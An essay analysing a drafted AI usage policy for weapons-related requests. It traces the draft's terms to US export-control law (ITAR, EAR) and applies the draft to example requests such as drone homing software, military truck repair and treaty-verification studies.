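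For conventional weapons, a reviewer would refuse a request if it concerns a weapon, the knowledge standard is met, and the answer would be forbidden help under either half of paragraph 3, unless an exclusion or an approval applies. The draft is more than twice as long as Anthropic's weapons section. Most users wouldn't read all of it, but an engineer whose request was refused would have something specific to argue about.

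### What the draft takes from the law

The object test in paragraph 2 starts from eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, including its releases for fasteners and general-purpose items. The biggest change is to the burden of proof. The ITAR require documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans, but few people who ask a model about a bracket have them, so the draft assumes that a part is ordinary until something suggests otherwise.

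The list of weapon parts comes partly from the EAR's definition of a ballistic missile's payload. BIS includes munitions, their release mechanisms, devices for "safing, arming, fuzing, or firing", some guidance equipment, and countermeasures such as jammers. The draft adds hardware and software for finding and tracking targets. It also replaces Anthropic's "lethal or destructive force" with a reference to combat or an attack, which excludes quarry charges and wrecking balls.

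Paragraph 3(a) takes the phrase "peculiarly responsible" from the EAR's definition of "required" technology. Few users know the control lists, so the paragraph in effect compares the project with its nearest civilian version instead of a control list entry. It is also narrower than the EAR for military equipment that isn't a weapon. For example, a model could help design the cargo floor of a military transport plane, which the EAR might control.

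The activities in paragraph 3(b) come from eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, except that the draft leaves out scrapping old weapons. The draft adds integration, from the State Department's 2015 proposal, and unlicensed purchases, from Anthropic's policy. It drops the condition that the recipient be foreign, which an AI company usually can't check. It also omits the part of the ITAR definition that covers military training and advice. A model could therefore explain infantry tactics to anyone, and a company would have to rely on its ban on violence to stop someone from using the model to plan a particular attack.

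The knowledge standard follows the EAR's definition closely, but the draft applies it more leniently. Just Security points out that civil export penalties don't depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even when a user tricked its model. But under paragraph 4 of the draft, a startup that took reasonable care and was deceived hasn't broken the rule. The permission to ask about a project comes from BIS's guidance on red flags, and a false answer would be evidence against the user.

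Paragraph 5 is modelled on an ITAR licence, except that the AI company grants the approval.

Most of paragraph 7 adapts eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, which excludes commonly taught principles and general system descriptions. The draft adds exclusions for history, policy analysis, journalism, fiction and arms control, because a usage policy should make clear that historians, for example, can ask about Hiroshima. But every exclusion stops applying once an answer becomes part of a particular weapon. The draft has no separate exclusion for fundamental research, because a dangerous result is still dangerous when the researcher intends to publish it.

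### The stricter tier

Paragraph 6 combines two parts of eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the broad ban on "support" and the "material contribution" standard. None of the EAR's standard licence exceptions applies to the rule's provisions on these weapons. The rule exempts clerical work, such as arranging shipments, only from its restrictions on computer chips. The draft therefore mentions clerical help and forbids a payroll request for a laboratory known to be making nerve agents, although the same request would be harmless for an army.

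The draft is stricter than the law in two ways. It applies to advice that *could* make a material contribution, whatever the user knows or claims. It also covers published material, which BIS's policy exempts from the support rules. The draft includes this material because selecting the useful facts may be the hardest part of the work on these weapons. A pupil can still ask how fission works, and a reporter can still ask what a nerve agent does to the body, because neither answer would help much in building a weapon.

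Testers need an exception because they have to ask a model forbidden questions to find out whether it will answer them. Lawfare warns that American export controls already obstruct this work, since many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign and sharing certain biological information with them can count as an export, even when this happens in San Francisco. The draft allows vetted testers of any nationality, but an American company would still have to follow the export rules.

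### Ten requests

The table assumes that each request comes from an ordinary account without special approval, and that the user has described the project truthfully.

| Request | Answer under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Homework on projectile motion | Allow | Schools teach it, even when the projectile is a cannonball |
| An amateur rocket's stability | Allow | The rocket isn't a weapon, and a stable flight is an ordinary safety goal |
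| Obstacle avoidance for a delivery drone | Allow | Any civilian drone needs it |
| Homing software for an armed drone | Refuse | It guides a weapon to its target, and the user has disclosed that the drone is armed |
| A military payroll system | Allow | It is a routine service |
| A treaty-verification study | Allow for conventional weapons; doubtful for nuclear ones | Arms control is excluded, but paragraph 6 limits the exclusion |
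| A novelist's scene about a bomb-maker | Allow, without working instructions | Fiction is excluded, but a usable design isn't |
| Maintenance of a military truck | Allow if unarmed; doubtful if it carries a weapon | The engine isn't a weapon part, but the weapon depends on it |
| Radar theory | Allow | Universities teach it |
| A purchase routed round a licence | Refuse for weapon parts; doubtful for other goods | The user is clearly evading a control, but perhaps not for a weapon |

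A classifier trained on weapons vocabulary could get several of the easy cases wrong, so they are worth including. For example, a standard radar lesson teaches that the echo from a small target weakens with the fourth power of its distance, so doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power if nothing else changes. Air-defence engineers and students revising for an exam both use that fact. The novelist loses little under the draft, since hardly any readers could tell whether the quantities in a thriller were right.

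The rocket request would be harder to judge if the user asked how to steer the rocket to a chosen point on the ground. A hobbyist might want that to recover the rocket, so the model should ask about the project before helping. The armed drone request is easy to judge only because the user was honest about the weapon. If someone asked for software to make a drone follow a car and mentioned no weapon, the model would have to ask what it was for, and a user who lied convincingly might get the software. The firm that makes interceptor drones could get the homing software if it had an approval under paragraph 5.

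### Three doubtful answers

An unarmed army truck isn't designed to injure anyone, so a model can explain how to replace its brakes. The draft covers only weapon parts, so if the truck carried a rocket launcher, the model could still help repair the engine needed to move the launcher into firing position. Extending the rule to the whole vehicle would prohibit that help, but it would also prohibit help with a frigate's galley.

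A compromise based on the ITAR would depend on the level of repair. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 124.2*, an American company needs no special agreement to train a foreign customer in the basic operation and maintenance of a weapon that the customer lawfully received. This exemption doesn't cover heavier workshop maintenance. An AI company could similarly help with an oil change on the launcher but refuse to help rebuild its gearbox. But the American exemption works because the government has already approved the customer, and the difficulty of a repair is a poor measure of danger. Allowing engine repairs is probably a smaller mistake than refusing them, since any competent diesel mechanic can do them without a model.

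The treaty-verification study is harder to classify. An analyst might ask how much nuclear material could disappear from a particular plant before inspectors noticed. Inspectors need that figure to improve their checks, but a government planning to steal from its own plant would find it just as useful. Paragraph 7 protects arms control work, but paragraph 6 overrides it if the answer could make a material contribution to a weapon, even when the analyst's purpose is good.

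On a cautious reading, the model could explain published inspection methods and their general limits but decline to do the calculation for a named plant. This would obstruct some of the people who do most to prevent nuclear proliferation. The written agreements in paragraph 6 would not help an independent institute, because they cover only governments and safety testers. Adding recognised verification researchers would fix this for established institutes, but the model would still refuse a doctoral student with the same question.

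In the last doubtful case, a user asks for emails to buy navigation sensors through a distributor in another country while concealing the real buyer. The concealment makes it highly probable that the user is evading a control, but not that the sensors are for a weapon, since a sanctioned airline might hide its purchases the same way to keep its planes flying. A reviewer can reasonably refuse under paragraph 4 if the hidden buyer is a missile factory, but the draft is unclear if nobody knows who the buyer is.

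Extending the weapons clause to every licensed item would settle the matter, but it would also apply a weapons rule to oil-drilling equipment and ordinary computer chips. A separate ban on evading export controls would avoid that, but the company would have to choose whose controls to enforce.
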